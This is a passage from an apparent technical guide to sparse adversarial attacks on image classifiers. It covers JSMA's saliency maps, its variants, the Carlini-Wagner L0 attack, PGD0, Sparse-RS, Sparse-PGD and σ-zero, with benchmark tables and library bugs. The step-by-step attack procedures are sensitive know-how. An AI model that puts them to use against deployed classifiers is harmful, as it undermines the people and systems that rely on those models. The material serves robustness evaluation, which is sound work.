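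Scionis and colleagues changed Auto-PGD to look for the smallest successful perturbation, so that one run can produce a whole curve of accuracy against ε. For each image, the attack starts with an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary based on the dual norm of the gradient, the same idea that gave 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 for the linear classifier under L-infinity. It then adjusts each image's budget by amounts that shrink over the run, and changes the step size in proportion. At its checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best adversarial example found so far.

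## Running the Jacobian-based saliency map attack

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only a few pixels, whereas FGSM and PGD change every pixel slightly. In its usual setting, JSMA raises each pixel it changes to the maximum value. It needs no loss function because it uses the derivatives of the model's outputs directly.

### Scoring the pixels

The attack begins by computing the Jacobian, which Papernot and colleagues called the "forward derivative" because they computed it layer by layer from the input to the output. Backpropagation gives the same matrix. The attack libraries CleverHans and torchattacks compute it with one backward pass per class.

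Papernot and colleagues showed why these derivatives are useful with a tiny network trained to round each of two inputs to 0 or 1 and compute their logical AND. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 moved the network's output from 0.11 to 0.95, even though the correct answer is 0 whenever the second input is below 0.5. The derivative is large around this jump and small wherever either input is close to 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change will have a large effect.

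In a classifier, the attacker wants the target class $t$ to overtake all the others. Write $z_j$ for the logit of class $j$, and for each pixel $i$ let

$$a_i=\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i},\qquad b_i=\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the effect of brightening the pixel on the target's logit, and $b_i$ is its effect on the sum of all the other logits. The saliency map for increasing pixels gives each one the score

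$$S^{+}(x,t)[i]=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a_i<0 \text{ or } b_i>0\\ a_i\,|b_i| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A pixel gets a score of zero if brightening it would lower the target's logit or raise the sum of the other logits. Because the score is a product, it favours pixels that have a reasonably large effect on both. A pixel with $a=3$ and $b=-3$ scores 9, while one with $a=5.9$ and $b=-0.1$ scores only 0.59.

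If the attacker darkens pixels instead, the signs are reversed:

$$S^{-}(x,t)[i]=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a_i>0 \text{ or } b_i<0\\ |a_i|\,b_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

### Choosing pixels in pairs

Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels meet both conditions. They therefore added up the derivatives of two pixels and applied the conditions to the sums, so that one pixel can make up for a small flaw in the other. They gave this example:

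| Pixels to brighten | Effect on the target, *a* | Effect on the other classes, *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| *q* | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| *p* and *q* | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

Pixel *p* fails because it slightly raises the other classes' scores, and *q* fails because it slightly lowers the target's score. Together they pass easily because each offsets the other's unwanted effect. Larger groups would allow more of this offsetting, but an MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million triples, and the attack has to rescore the candidates after every change.

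### A run from start to finish

For one image and one target class, the attack that brightens pixels goes as follows:

1. List the pixels that are still below 1.
2. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
3. Score every pair of listed pixels and take the pair with the highest score.
4. Add θ to both pixels and clip them to the valid range.
5. Take any pixel that has reached 0 or 1 off the list.
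6. Run the model. Stop if it outputs the target class. Otherwise return to step 2, until the attack reaches its limit or runs out of pixels.

In the published algorithm, the list of candidate pixels initially includes every pixel, so the attack can waste part of a step on a pixel that is already white. CleverHans and torchattacks exclude these pixels from the start.

Sometimes no pair of pixels scores above zero. The torchattacks code still selects a pair, normally the first pixel in the image twice, and continues until it reaches the limit. The result looks like an ordinary failure, but an evaluator can recognise it by counting the changed pixels, which will be far fewer than the limit allows.

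The limit is Υ, the largest percentage of pixels that the attack may change. As each iteration changes two pixels, an MNIST image allows

$$\left\lfloor\frac{784\cdot\Upsilon}{2\cdot 100}\right\rfloor$$

iterations. At Υ = 14.5% the fraction is 56.84, which rounds down to 56 iterations, or 112 pixels. The torchattacks code rounds up, to 57 iterations and 114 pixels, which slightly exceeds the stated limit. The default settings differ much more: torchattacks stops at 10% of the features, while CleverHans lets the attack change all of them. A success rate for "JSMA with default settings" therefore means little unless the reader knows which library produced it.

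The other parameter, θ, is the amount added to each chosen pixel. Papernot and colleagues used θ = 1, which turns a pixel fully on in one step, because smaller values made the attack change more pixels. With θ = 0.5, their algorithm can change the same pixel twice, because a pixel remains a candidate until it reaches 0 or 1. CleverHans and torchattacks drop each pixel after one change, so with θ = 0.5 no pixel can change by more than 0.5.

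A negative θ should darken pixels, but a sign error in the CleverHans code makes it brighten them. The code correctly selects pixels that would help if they were darker, but then subtracts the negative θ, which raises their values. It enforces only the lower end of the valid range, so a white pixel can end up with a value of 2. Checking the range of the finished images, as well as the number of changed pixels, would reveal this.

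To measure general robustness, the evaluator has to run the attack against every wrong class and keep the smallest change that works. If the user names no target, torchattacks adds 1 to the label and takes the result modulo 10. On MNIST, this tests only one of the nine wrong classes for each image. On a dataset with 100 classes, this default targets only the first ten. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) proposes versions that need no target.

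### Logits or probabilities

Papernot and colleagues wrote their formulas with the model's output probabilities but used the logits in their experiments. They explained that softmax produces extreme derivatives, which make the map less accurate.

Using probabilities also removes half of the information in the score. Probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever the target class gains, the other classes lose in total:

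$$\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial x_i}=-\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i}.$$

Softmax probabilities sum to one, so when the saliency map is computed from them, the two factors in the score are equal in size. For any pixel that raises the target's probability, the score is $(\partial p_t/\partial x_i)^2$. The condition on the other classes never excludes a pixel that meets the condition on the target. Searching through pairs is also unnecessary, because the best pair is always the two pixels with the largest derivatives of $p_t$. Logits have no fixed sum, so their two factors can differ and the pair search matters.

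Carlini and Wagner named the version that uses logits JSMA-Z and the one that uses probabilities JSMA-F. Papernot and colleagues, who invented the attack, had published results from both. Carlini and Wagner learned from the team that it had switched to probabilities when testing a defence called defensive distillation.

JSMA-Z gives every class the same weight, however unlikely it is. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that if the least likely class has a logit of −100, raising it to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero. Yet if a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the unlikely class's logit by 15, JSMA-Z will not use that pixel.

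The opposite mistake is also possible, as Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, noted: a pixel can meet both conditions and still make the target less likely. The derivative of the target's log-probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial x_i}=(1-p_t)\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}-\sum_{k\neq t}p_k\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i},$$

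which weights each competing class by its probability. Suppose the original class has a probability of 0.50, the target 0.49 and a third class 0.01, and that brightening a pixel changes their logits at rates of 3, 1 and −5. JSMA-Z sees $a=1$ and $b=3-5=-2$, and accepts the pixel with a score of 2. But the formula gives 0.51 × 1 − (0.50 × 3 − 0.01 × 5) = −0.94, so the target's probability falls. Almost all of the apparent benefit came from lowering a class that was never a competitor.

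Carlini and Wagner ran both versions, with no limit on the number of changes, on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. The table gives the average number of changes in successful attacks. "Easiest" is the wrong class that needed the fewest changes for each image, and "hardest" is the one that needed the most.

| Dataset and version | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
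| MNIST, logits | 20 | 56 | 180 |
| MNIST, probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, logits | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| CIFAR-10, probabilities | 25 | 110 | 240 |

Every attack succeeded except for 2% of those that used logits against the hardest MNIST target. Probabilities worked better on MNIST and logits on CIFAR-10, so an evaluator gets a tighter bound by running both and keeping the smaller change for each image. As in PGD with cross-entropy, the derivatives in JSMA-F can round to zero if the model is nearly certain of its answer. The "easiest target" column is the relevant one for general robustness, and its numbers are less than half those for a random target.

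The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) uses another score. In the GitHub issue *Some question about computing the adversarial saliency map in JSMA attack*, the user HIT1180300227 pointed out that ART picks features from the target's gradient alone and ignores the other classes. Someone replying agreed and suggested that the missing terms are often small. The user's attack had still cut an intrusion detector's accuracy from 90% to 20%. Leaving out the other classes can change which features the attack selects if the model outputs logits, but not if it outputs probabilities, because the full score is then the square of the target's derivative.

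### The MNIST experiment

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a LeNet, an early type of convolutional network for reading handwritten digits, that was about 99% accurate. They first took one image of each digit and tried to make the network classify it as each of the nine other digits, with no limit on how many pixels the attack could change. All 90 attacks succeeded, changing between 2 and 108 pixels.

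The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets. With nine targets per image, there were 270,000 attempts, all with θ = 1 and Υ = 14.5%. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of them, changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32, in the successful attempts. The success rates on the three sets were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, so whether the network had trained on an image made no visible difference.

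These figures are for targeted attacks, but they also give an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy. On the test set, 2,655 of the 90,000 attempts (2.95%) failed. An image withstands the attack only if all nine attempts on it fail, so at most 295 of the 10,000 images withstood it. With a budget of 112 pixels, the network's robust accuracy is therefore at most about 3%.

Darkening pixels (θ = −1) worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggested that removing ink takes away information the network needs to recognise any digit. It may matter as much that most of an MNIST image is already black, so the attack has few pixels to choose from. The successful attempts changed slightly fewer pixels on average (3.62%), but this does not mean darkening is more efficient, because the average leaves out the 35% of attempts that failed, which probably needed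 the most changes.

The team also ran the attack on an all-black image to see what the saliency map picks out. For targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, a person could recognise the digit the attack had drawn. They took this as a sign that the map finds the pixels that matter for each class. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with a stronger attack of their own, none of the digits were recognisable. Evidently an attack can fool the network without drawing a readable digit, and JSMA had drawn more than necessary.

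The 97% success rate does not hold for every LeNet network. Combey and colleagues trained one with 99.49% test accuracy, and JSMA with the same limit succeeded in only 87.34% of attempts, changing 45 pixels on average. On another network with 98.94% accuracy, it succeeded in 96.7% of attempts. Two networks are too few to show that higher accuracy made the first one harder to attack.

Both teams also retrained a network with JSMA examples added to its training data, which made it modestly more robust to the attack. After Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 examples, the success rate fell by 7.2% and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%. Combey and colleagues added 20,000 for their more accurate network, and the success rate fell from 87.34% to 77.94%. Two JSMA variants that they also ran on the retrained network still succeeded in about 85% of attempts. Neither team reported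 testing its retrained network with a different kind of sparse attack, so the results are little evidence of robustness to such attacks.

### Hardness and adversarial distance

Success varied with the pair of digits. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, and those of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. This is partly because the attack can only add ink when θ = 1, which makes it difficult to get a thick digit to look like a thin one.

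Papernot and colleagues wanted a single number for each pair of a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, which they called hardness:

$$H(s,t)\approx\frac12\sum_{k=2}^{K}(d_{k-1}+d_k)(r_k-r_{k-1}).$$

They ran the attack with nine limits on the percentage of pixels it could change ($K=9$), from 0.3% to 38.3%. At the $k$-th limit, $r_k$ is the success rate and $d_k$ is the average percentage of pixels changed. The sum approximates the area under the curve of average change against success rate.

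Hardness ranks class pairs sensibly only if the attack eventually succeeds on nearly all images of every pair. Consider two invented pairs tested with three limits, where the successful attacks changed 2%, 4% and 6% of the pixels on average:

| Pair | Success rates | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20%, 60%, 100% | 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 |
| B | 5%, 10%, 20% | 0.05 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 = 0.65 |

The attack fails on most images of pair B even at the highest limit, yet B gets the lower hardness because the sum covers only the success rates that the attack reached. If every attack on a pair failed, its hardness would be zero. This probably had little effect on the LeNet results, since most attacks succeeded well below the highest limit, but it could reverse the ranking of pairs on a robust network.

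Computing hardness requires thousands of attacks, so Papernot and colleagues looked for a way to predict it for a single image. They proposed the adversarial distance,

$$A(x,t)=1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[S(x,t)[i]>0\big],$$

where $M$ is the number of features. It is the share of pixels with a score of zero at the start of the attack. If 196 of 784 pixels have a positive score, the distance is 0.75. In practice they counted pairs of pixels instead. A distance close to 1 is supposed to mean that the image is hard to push into the target class.

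As evidence, they averaged the distance over 1,000 samples for each pair of digits and compared the chart of these averages with the chart of hardness. The similarity suggests that the measure captures something about these classes in this network. It is weaker evidence that the measure works on individual images, which was its purpose, because averages can agree even when the predictions for single images are poor. Stutz, who summarised the paper on the website ShortScience, liked the measure because it depends on the trained model and not on any particular loss.

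The measure does not depend on the loss, but it counts the pixels that would help an attacker and ignores how much each one would help. Suppose brightening one pixel is enough to change the answer for an image, and no other pixel has a positive score. The distance is then 783/784, or 0.999. If half the pixels in another image have positive scores, but brightening all of them together could not change the answer, the distance is 0.5. The measure therefore rates the first image as more robust, although it is easier to attack.

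Papernot and colleagues then defined the robustness of a whole network $F$ as the smallest adversarial distance over all images and targets:

$$R(F)=\min_{(x,t)}A(x,t).$$

They left open whether an average would work better than the minimum. Either way, two networks that give identical answers can get different scores. For example, suppose the same large multiple of the image's total brightness is added to all ten logits of a fragile ten-class network. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so every adversarial example still works. But brightening any pixel now raises the sum of the nine non-target logits, so every pixel scores zero and $R(F)$ rises to its maximum of 1. The same change would stop JSMA-Z from finding any pixels to change.

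If the measure uses probabilities instead of logits, the added brightness makes no difference, but the measure still does not account for the size of each effect. Neither version is a distance in the ordinary sense, and $R(F)$ should not be used to measure robustness in an evaluation. A curve of accuracy against the pixel limit, which shows how many pixels successful attacks changed, is much easier to interpret.

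### Greedy choices

Papernot and colleagues described their algorithm as a best-first search without backtracking. At each step it changes the pair of pixels that currently looks best, and with θ = 1 it never returns to a pixel it has changed. Later changes may make an early one unnecessary, but the early change stays in the final image and in the count of changed pixels.

The score can also mislead because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, while θ = 1 is the largest change possible. The score doesn't account for how far a pixel can still move, a weakness that Combey and colleagues addressed in one of their variants. For example, a pixel at 0.95 with a derivative of 10 can raise the target's logit by only about 0.5 before it reaches 1, while a black pixel with a derivative of 2 could raise it by 2.

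JSMA's pixel count is therefore an upper limit on the smallest change that works, and it may be far too high. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST test with random targets, their L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 or 56 for JSMA. The L0 attack starts with all the pixels and removes those it does not need. After a successful JSMA attack, an evaluator can remove some of the excess by restoring the changed pixels one at a time and keeping each restoration that leaves the answer wrong. This takes one forward pass per pixel to check that the smaller change still works.

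### The cost of scoring every pair

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

| Input | Features | Pairs to score at each step |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST image | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 4.7 million |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 11.3 billion |

CleverHans and torchattacks store the scores in a square matrix with one row and one column per feature, so each pair appears twice. For the largest image in the table, the matrix has 22.7 billion entries, or about 91 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that JSMA ran out of memory on ImageNet pictures of this size with a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Scoring the pairs in blocks would avoid the memory problem, but the attack would still have to compute 11.3 billion scores for every two features it changes.

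Carlini and Wagner used ImageNet images of 299 by 299 pixels and estimated that the pair search would take about 2^36 operations per step. They reported that both versions of JSMA failed on every ImageNet image, and that success dropped dramatically without the pair search. But JSMA-F doesn't need the search, because taking the two largest derivatives gives the same pair. JSMA-F's failure on ImageNet is therefore a result of how they ran it, and does not show what the attack could achieve there.

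Computing the Jacobian adds to JSMA's running time. With one backward pass per class, 56 iterations on MNIST take 560 backward passes for one target and up to 5,040 for all nine targets. A 20-step PGD attack takes 20 backward passes. Gao and colleagues found that an untargeted version of JSMA, limited to eight changes, took about 12 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 61 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

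Most of these backward passes are avoidable. The score uses only the target's derivatives and the sum of the other classes' derivatives. Since the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, an evaluator can add up the other logits and backpropagate once from that sum and once from the target logit. Each step then takes two passes, however many classes there are. Attacking many images at once also saves time. Combey and colleagues needed 3,964 seconds to attack 1,000 MNIST images one by one, and about 250 seconds in a single batch.

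Computation time hardly matters on small inputs. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues generated each MNIST example in less than a second. A record with 50 features has only 1,225 feature pairs. JSMA is still used outside image recognition. For example, *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) applies it to models that detect anomalies in industrial equipment.

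## Stronger ways to test robustness to changes in a few inputs

JSMA often changes several times as many inputs as necessary. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed far fewer on the same networks. The table gives the average number of inputs changed in successful attacks, using whichever version of JSMA (logits or probabilities) changed fewer.

| Dataset and target class | JSMA | Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack |
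|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 17 | 8.5 |
| MNIST, random | 45 | 16 |
| MNIST, hardest | 100 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 20 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 58 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 150 | 24 |

JSMA made two to six times as many changes as the other attack. With a limit of 10 changes, a test using JSMA would probably count as robust many CIFAR-10 images that the other attack can break.

A test that limits how many inputs an attack can change shows how large the error can be. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) let several attacks change 50 of the 50,176 pixels in ImageNet pictures. To run JSMA with 1,000 classes, they replaced its saliency map with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and changed the pixel with the largest gradient at each step. Under this attack, a VGG network, a standard image classifier, misclassified 42.6% of 500 images. Their own attack,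 a random search that uses no gradients, raised this to 98.2%, which lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy from 57.4% to 1.8%.

Judging by the success rates, the network misclassified about 24% of the images before the attack, so the JSMA adaptation fooled it on only about a quarter of the images it had classified correctly. The original JSMA might have done better, because the adaptation leaves out the search over pairs of inputs.

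### Why a count is hard to minimise

The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed, so changing a pixel by 0.001 adds as much to it as changing the pixel by 1. Each pixel's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the pixel changes, then stays constant. The derivative is therefore zero wherever it exists, so a gradient method can't use it to choose a direction.

The attacker must also choose which pixels to change, and there are more than 10^41 ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) notes that finding the smallest L0 change is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

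The set of allowed changes is also harder to work with, because averaging two allowed changes can break the limit. If the limit is one pixel, changing only the first pixel is allowed, and so is changing only the second, but the average of these two changes alters both. With an L-infinity or L2 budget, the average of two allowed changes is always allowed, so PGD can move gradually from one to the other.

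Croce and colleagues note that choosing which features to change is easy in a linear two-class model whose features are all 0 or 1. Flipping a feature changes the score by the same amount regardless of the other features, so the best *k* flips are the *k* that individually help most. In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel can depend on the others.

### Better saliency maps

The non-targeted version of JSMA in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* looks for pairs of pixels that lower the true class's score and raise the others' scores. It stops at any wrong answer, so one run replaces the nine needed to try every wrong class on MNIST. The maximal version also removes the need to choose beforehand between brightening and darkening pixels. At each step, it scores every pair for every class in both directions and makes the change with the highest score. It records earlier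 changes to avoid reversing them.

The paper tested these versions with no limit on the number of changes. The table gives the average number of features changed when the attacks used probabilities. For targeted JSMA, the average includes only the easiest target for each image.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, brightening | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Targeted, darkening | 16.9 | 32.3 | 19.3 |
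| Non-targeted, brightening | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Non-targeted, darkening | 17.8 | 34.2 | 23.5 |
| Maximal | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

The non-targeted attack needed only slightly more changes than the best of the targeted runs, so its main benefit is convenience. The maximal attack is a greedy search, like JSMA, so having more options at every step did not guarantee that it would need fewer changes. It needed the fewest on MNIST but not on the other two datasets.

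The choice between logits and probabilities matters far more on some defended networks. The paper also attacked networks trained with defensive distillation, which makes the logits very large. All the versions that used probabilities succeeded on at most 5% of images, while those that used logits succeeded on at least 95%. The success with logits contradicts Carlini and Wagner, who found that both kinds of JSMA failed on distilled networks.

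*Weights.* Combey and colleagues changed the score itself. Their weighted JSMA multiplies each competing class's derivative by that class's probability $p_j$, so the second factor becomes

$$b_i^{W}=\sum_{j\neq t}p_j\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

JSMA accepted a harmful pixel in the earlier example with class probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The second factor is now 0.50 × 3 − 0.01 × 5 = 1.45, which is positive, so the attack rejects the pixel.

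Taylor JSMA also multiplies both factors by $1-x_i$, which is how much the pixel's value can still increase, so it no longer favours pixels that are already almost white.

Combey and colleagues tested the three versions against every wrong class, with a limit of 112 changes:

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST changes | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 |
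| Weighted | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 |
| Taylor | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 |

The averages cover only successful attacks. They probably understate the improvement, because the newer versions also succeeded on images where JSMA failed, and these tend to need more changes. The Taylor version was 1.4 times as fast as JSMA when attacking MNIST images one at a time, mostly because it needed fewer steps.

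### Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack

JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds more. Carlini and Wagner start with permission to change every pixel and gradually withdraw it. For a target class $t$, their attack goes as follows:

1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Using only the allowed pixels, search for a small L2 change δ that produces the target class. The search minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta)$, where $f=\max(\max_{i\neq t}z_i-z_t,\,0)$ is zero once no other class's logit is above the target's.
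3. If the search fails, double *c*, which gives more weight to reaching the target, and try again.
4. After a success, multiply each pixel's change by the derivative of $f$ with respect to that pixel. This estimates how much the pixel contributes to the attack.
5. Freeze the pixel that contributes least at its original value.
6. Repeat the search from the previous solution. Stop when it fails even at the largest permitted *c*, and return the last success.

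The attack doesn't need a derivative of the number of changed pixels, because the L2 search is smooth and the freezing step removes pixels one by one. When Carlini and Wagner froze the pixel with the smallest change instead of using the estimate in step 4, the attack changed 1.5 times as many pixels. The method is greedy, since a frozen pixel can never return, so the final set may not be the smallest possible.

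The attack succeeded on every ImageNet picture tested. It changed an average of 48 pixels when any wrong class counted as success, 410 when the target class was random, and 5,200 when the target was the least likely class.

The main drawback is the time it takes. Combey and colleagues compared several non-targeted attacks on the first 1,000 test images of GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes. Each attack targeted the same network and could change at most 3.7% of an image's 3,072 colour values.

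| Attack | Success | Average changes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.7 | 1.0 hours |
| Non-targeted Taylor JSMA | 96.87% | 15.9 | 11 minutes |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 19.0 | 2.1 hours |
| Maximal weighted JSMA | 99.37% | 15.5 | 1.8 hours |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 97.81% | 13.6 | 72 hours |

On this network, the best JSMA variants came within about two changes of the much slower attack. The exact speed ratio is less reliable. Carlini and Wagner say their attack is 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised JSMA, but declined to publish exact times because some of their implementations ran many attacks in parallel and others did not.

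### PGD with a limit on pixels

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, adapted PGD to a limit of *k* pixels. Their attack, PGD₀, takes a gradient step on all the pixels and then projects the result onto the set of images with at most *k* changed pixels. For a greyscale image, if a pixel started at $x_i$ and the step moved it to $y_i$, the projection works like this:

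1. Clip $y_i$ to the valid range to get $z_i$.
2. Compute the pixel's gain, $(y_i-x_i)^2-(y_i-z_i)^2$.
3. Keep the clipped values of the *k* pixels with the largest gains, and restore all the others to their original values.

Suppose *k* is 1 and a step moves one pixel from 0.9 to 1.4 and another from 0.2 to 0.6. The first pixel's gain is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, because most of its movement was outside the valid range. The second pixel's gain is 0.16, so the attack keeps the change to the second pixel. This choice gives the allowed image closest in L2 distance to the result of the gradient step. For colour images, the attack adds up the gains of a pixel's three colour values.

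The projection is exact, but the search easily gets stuck. Suppose the attack has already changed pixel A by 0.5, which gives A a gain of 0.25, but pixel B would be a better choice. If each step moves B by 0.1, B's gain is only 0.01, so the projection resets B to its original value every time. B can replace A only if a single step moves B by more than 0.5.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives another reason why such methods are weak. They use a linear approximation to choose changes that span a pixel's full range, and the approximation can fail for changes that large.

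In the ImageNet test with 50 pixels, PGD₀ raised the VGG network's error to 87.0%, about twice the error under the JSMA adaptation but 11 points lower than under random search.

### Random search with Sparse-RS

Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, needs only the model's class scores:

1. Choose *k* pixels at random and set each of their colour values to 0 or 1 at random.
2. Restore some of these pixels, and change the same number of new ones to random extreme colours.
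3. Run the model. Keep the new image if it reduces the true class's lead over the strongest wrong class. Otherwise, go back to the previous image.
4. Repeat until the answer is wrong or the attack reaches its limit on queries, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on.

Every candidate is built to satisfy the limit on pixels, so enforcing the limit requires neither a gradient nor a projection. With *k* = 50, the attack swaps seven or eight pixels at first and only one at the end. A misleading derivative can't affect the search because the attack runs the model on each full-size change.

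On the VGG network, Sparse-RS needed a median of 88 queries per image, but the mean was 737 because some images needed far more. In targeted attacks with 150 pixels and up to 100,000 queries, it reached a randomly chosen target class on 98.2% of images, compared with 62.8% for PGD₀ and 0.4% for the JSMA adaptation.

Sparse-RS always changes as many pixels as its limit allows, so it does not search for the smallest change. To plot accuracy against the number of changed pixels, an evaluator has to run it again at each limit.

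### Sparse-PGD

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) separates the choice of pixels from the choice of colours. The change to pixel *i* is $\delta_i=m_i u_i$, where $u_i$ is a proposed colour change and $m_i$ is 1 for the *k* selected pixels and 0 for the rest. Each pixel has a score, and the attack selects the *k* pixels with the highest scores.

1. Start with random colour changes and random scores.
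2. Select the *k* pixels with the highest scores, apply their colour changes, and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Update the colour changes with the sign of the gradient, as in L-infinity PGD, but with only the valid pixel range as a limit.
4. Update the scores in the direction that raises the loss. Selecting the top *k* has no useful derivative, so this step uses the derivative of a smooth function instead.
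5. Stop if the model's answer is wrong. If the selection has not changed for three steps in a row, draw new random scores.

A pixel outside the selection can build up its score over many steps, so pixel B in the PGD₀ example could eventually replace A. Zhong and Liu use two versions of step 3. The projected version updates the colours of only the selected pixels. The unprojected version updates the colours of all pixels, which explores more but follows the actual gradient less closely.

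They combined both versions with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called Sparse-AutoAttack. Each attack gets up to 10,000 steps and runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set when the attacks could change 20 pixels. For Sparse-PGD, it gives the lower of the two versions' results.

| Model's training | Unattacked | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble |
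|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity changes (PORT) | 84.6% | 21.4% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Against L1 changes (APGD) | 80.7% | 39.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Against PGD₀ (TRADES) | 90.0% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Against Sparse-PGD (TRADES) | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

The fourth model kept 61.1% accuracy against the attack it had trained on but only 4.5% against the ensemble. Even for the last model, which was much more robust, the best gradient attack gave a bound 20 points higher than the ensemble's. Zhong and Liu attribute such gaps to gradient masking, which they found was common in sparse attacks. On the L1 model, by contrast, Sparse-PGD was stronger than random search.

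On 1,000 images and the last model in the table, the projected version took 42 minutes, the unprojected version 45, Sparse-RS 59 and the whole ensemble 148. PGD₀ took 750 minutes and gave a weaker result than any of them.

### σ-zero

Cinà and colleagues replace the count with a smooth approximation:

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},\qquad \sigma=0.001.$$

An unchanged feature adds 0, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and a change of 0.5 adds 0.996. The approximation has a useful derivative near zero, so gradient descent can shrink small changes further. Their attack, σ-zero, works as follows:

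1. Start from the original image, with a threshold of 0.3.
2. Take a gradient step that lowers the sum of two terms: the true class's lead over the strongest wrong class, and the smooth count divided by the number of features, *d*. Once the answer is wrong, the first term is zero and only the count matters.
3. Clip the result to the valid range, then undo every change smaller than the threshold.
4. If the model's answer is wrong, raise the threshold slightly so that fewer changes survive. If it is right, lower the threshold.
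5. Reduce the step size and repeat, remembering the successful image with the fewest changes.

σ-zero needs the threshold because, with the smooth count alone, the attack changed every feature by a small amount. Since σ-zero looks for the smallest change, one run gives a bound at every budget.

### Comparing the attacks on one model

Cinà and colleagues compared these attacks on a robust CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues. They measured the budget in colour values, so a budget of 24 could affect 8 to 24 pixels. The gradient attacks had 1,000 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, and Sparse-RS had 2,000 forward passes. Times are averages per image at the budget of 24.

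| Attack | Success at 24 | Success at 50 | Success at 100 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 38.2% | 59.7% | 87.2% | 0.78 s |
| Sparse-RS | 72.5% | 86.6% | 94.3% | 0.36 s |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 66.4% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 0.41 s |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 66.3% | 91.1% | 99.8% | 0.41 s |
| σ-zero | 77.1% | 95.3% | 99.95% | 0.29 s |

When attacks can change up to 24 colour values, PGD₀ alone gives an upper bound of about 62% on robust accuracy, while σ-zero lowers it to 23%. When run without a fixed budget, σ-zero changed a median of 11 colour values in its successful attacks on this model.

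Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero was the strongest in 17 of 18 such comparisons. The exception was another CIFAR-10 model, on which unprojected Sparse-PGD was slightly better. But Sparse-RS had 2,000 queries, a fifth of what it had in the other two papers, and Zhong and Liu found that it gets much weaker when queries are limited. Also, none of the models was trained against L0 attacks, and Sparse-RS had its largest advantage on models that were.

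*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, published in November 2026, calls Sparse-PGD the strongest white-box attack for a fixed pixel budget. This does not necessarily conflict with the results for σ-zero, because those count colour values rather than pixels.

### When JSMA is still a reasonable choice

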